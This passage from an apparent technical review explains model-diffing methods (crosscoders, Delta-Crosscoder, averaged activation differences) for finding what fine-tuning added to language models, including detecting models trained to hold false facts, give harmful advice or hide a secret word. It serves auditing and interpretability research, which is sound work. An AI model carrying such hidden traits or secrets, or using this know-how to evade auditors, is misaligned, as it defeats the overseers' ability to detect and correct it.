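They also tested BatchTopK, a different way of keeping activations sparse. It has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, up to a fixed average number per token. Two copies of a feature take up one more of these places than a single shared feature does, so training now favors the shared version.

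The next table gives the number of features each crosscoder marked as specific to the fine-tuned model. "False" means the ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Training | Marked, L1 | False, L1 | Marked, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
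| Meditron3, from Gemma 2 2B | medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron, from Qwen 1.5B | reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off of 0.6 is generous, because a feature that the base model uses half as strongly as the fine-tuned model still counts as new. With a cut-off of 0.2, only 13 of the 3,176 L1 features for Gemma would count as new, compared with 301 of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features.

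### What chat training added to Gemma

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 73,728 features at layer 13, the middle of the model. Of these, 62,373 (85%) were shared, 134 were chat-only and five were base-only. The remaining 15% or so fell between the categories, though some may hardly ever activate.

Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions, and others to stereotypes, false statements by the user, jokes, or questions about the model's feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues tested two of the refusal features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's vectors. When asked how to make cheese, the model first refused on safety grounds with one feature added and warned against stereotypes with the other, but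 it went on to answer the question both times.

A shared feature may still have changed during fine-tuning, because the label depends only on length and the feature's two directions may point different ways. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. For the other 39%, the directions differed by at least about 26 degrees, which may substantially change what the features do.

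The crosscoder also misses part of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's vectors at layer 13 with the base model's, then added the difference that the crosscoder's features capture. This closed 78% of the gap in the model's predictions for the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, but only 59% over full answers. Adding the part of the chat model's vectors that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over full answers than adding the features did. The 85% is therefore a share of only the features the crosscoder found, and the part it missed could contain more new ones.

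BatchTopK may also be biased towards shared features. If a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, it reduces the total error by 1.2, so training will favor it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. The crosscoders consistently learned these later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model helped them find more of the 102, but usually produced more false discoveries. So while the L1 penalty greatly exaggerated the number of new features in Gemma, the corrected count of 134 may be too low.

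### Small changes from narrow training

This bias matters most when fine-tuning teaches a model one narrow thing, because the few features involved contribute little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2.$$

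Here the W matrices are the two decoders, and z_Δ is the list of activations with all the shared features set to zero. The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features, and only the other 80% can help predict the difference. They also have both models answer the same general prompts, then run all the answers through both models, which brings out differences in behaviour.

The method was tested on ten models that other researchers had given unusual traits. Two had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice on money, medicine or sport, one hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A method succeeded if it found a feature that was most active on relevant text and that changed the model's behaviour in the expected way when used for steering.

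Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and an earlier crosscoder with a reserved shared section succeeded on six. Kassem and colleagues count four successes for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders, though they list five for one of them. These results depend partly on human judgement about what counts as the expected behaviour.

A check for false discoveries applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the unshared features had almost equal lengths in both copies, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. This is an easy test, because the difference between identical models is exactly zero for every token. A harder test would use two models that differ slightly for no interesting reason, such as two copies trained a little further on different samples of ordinary web text.

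Steering the original model gave more direct evidence about whether the features were new. One fine-tuned model had learned that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the direction they had found. The direction for harmful advice had a similar effect on models that had never received the harmful training. Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that the original model already had the capability but did not normally use it.

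This may be true of harmful advice, which is common in pretraining text, but it is less convincing for a made-up fact. A strong enough push along a direction about cakes, ovens and heat can carry new information into the later layers. This shows that those layers can use the direction, but not that the original model ever produced it. When the original model was steered along the cat-loving model's direction, it wrote about dogs, cats and dolphins, so it seems to have had a general direction for animals, which fine-tuning narrowed to cats.

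### Traces on unrelated text

An even simpler method works on narrowly trained models without any dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer vector from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples:

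$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( h_{i,j}^{\text{ft}} - h_{i,j}^{\text{base}} \big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5.$$

The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers inserted the difference into a model and recorded which words it made likely, 20 to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant at the most informative position. For the model trained on false baking facts, the relevant words included "Culinary". Steering with the difference also produced text like the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one steered model wrote a cake recipe and another wrote advice to buy high-growth stocks.

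To measure how much this method reveals, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and the same four kinds of trait as in the Delta-Crosscoder study. With the results and five further questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results, but with 50 questions, did so for 39%. The agent with the results identified more specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

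The researchers think that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, whatever the input. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's vectors to their old values along the average difference only:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}},$$

where P keeps only the part of a vector along that difference. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text in all three families tested, so the constant signal had been useful there. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models became better, as the overfitting account predicts. Gemma became slightly worse, but resetting its vectors along other directions had a similar effect.

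Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method therefore works well on the artificial models that safety researchers often study but may reveal little about an ordinary assistant.

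Clustering could not detect this kind of trace, because adding the same vector to every word's representation in a layer leaves the distances between them unchanged. CKA and Procrustes distance would not change either, because both subtract the average first. Comparing clusters can therefore suggest that every concept survived fine-tuning unchanged, even though the model now represents cakes in every text it processes.

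### New features or stronger old ones

Chopra's results and those of Harrasse and colleagues broadly agree with the cluster studies that the later layers change most. The finding that 85% of features in Gemma were shared also seems compatible with general word groups surviving in BERT's lower layers. But that figure comes from one middle layer of a chat model, while Durrani and colleagues found the sharpest losses in the last layers of models trained to give a single label. A crosscoder trained on the last layer of a sentiment classifier might have many fewer shared features.

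The two methods can also describe the same change very differently. If a crosscoder learned one feature for each coordinate in the earlier three-dimensional example of nouns and verbs in film reviews, the decoder lengths and scores would be:

| Feature | Length before | Length after | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good review | 1 | 10 | 0.95 | only in fine-tuned model |
| about the acting | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | shared |
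| noun | 5 | 1 | 0.10 | only in base model |

Fine-tuning neither created nor removed any features here, but the crosscoder labels one feature as new and another as lost, and the clusters change from parts of speech to groups tied to good or bad reviews. The check by Minder and colleagues would not correct the "new" label, because the base model has the "good review" feature at a tenth of its strength after fine-tuning, well below even the strict cut-off of 0.2. Strengthening an existing distinction can therefore produce both a polarised concept and a "new" feature.

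A feature can also keep its strength but become active in different situations. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. The chat model seems to have kept these directions but to use them in new contexts. Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish such a feature from a truly new one.

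To help separate the two possibilities, one could train a probe for each supposedly new feature, using the base model's vectors to predict when the feature is active in the fine-tuned model. If the probe did well on new text, the base model already contained the necessary information, and fine-tuning had at most given it a stronger or more convenient form. If the probe failed even with plenty of training data, that would be much stronger evidence that the feature was new. The same test on BERT before and after training on film reviews would show how much of each polarised concept was already there.
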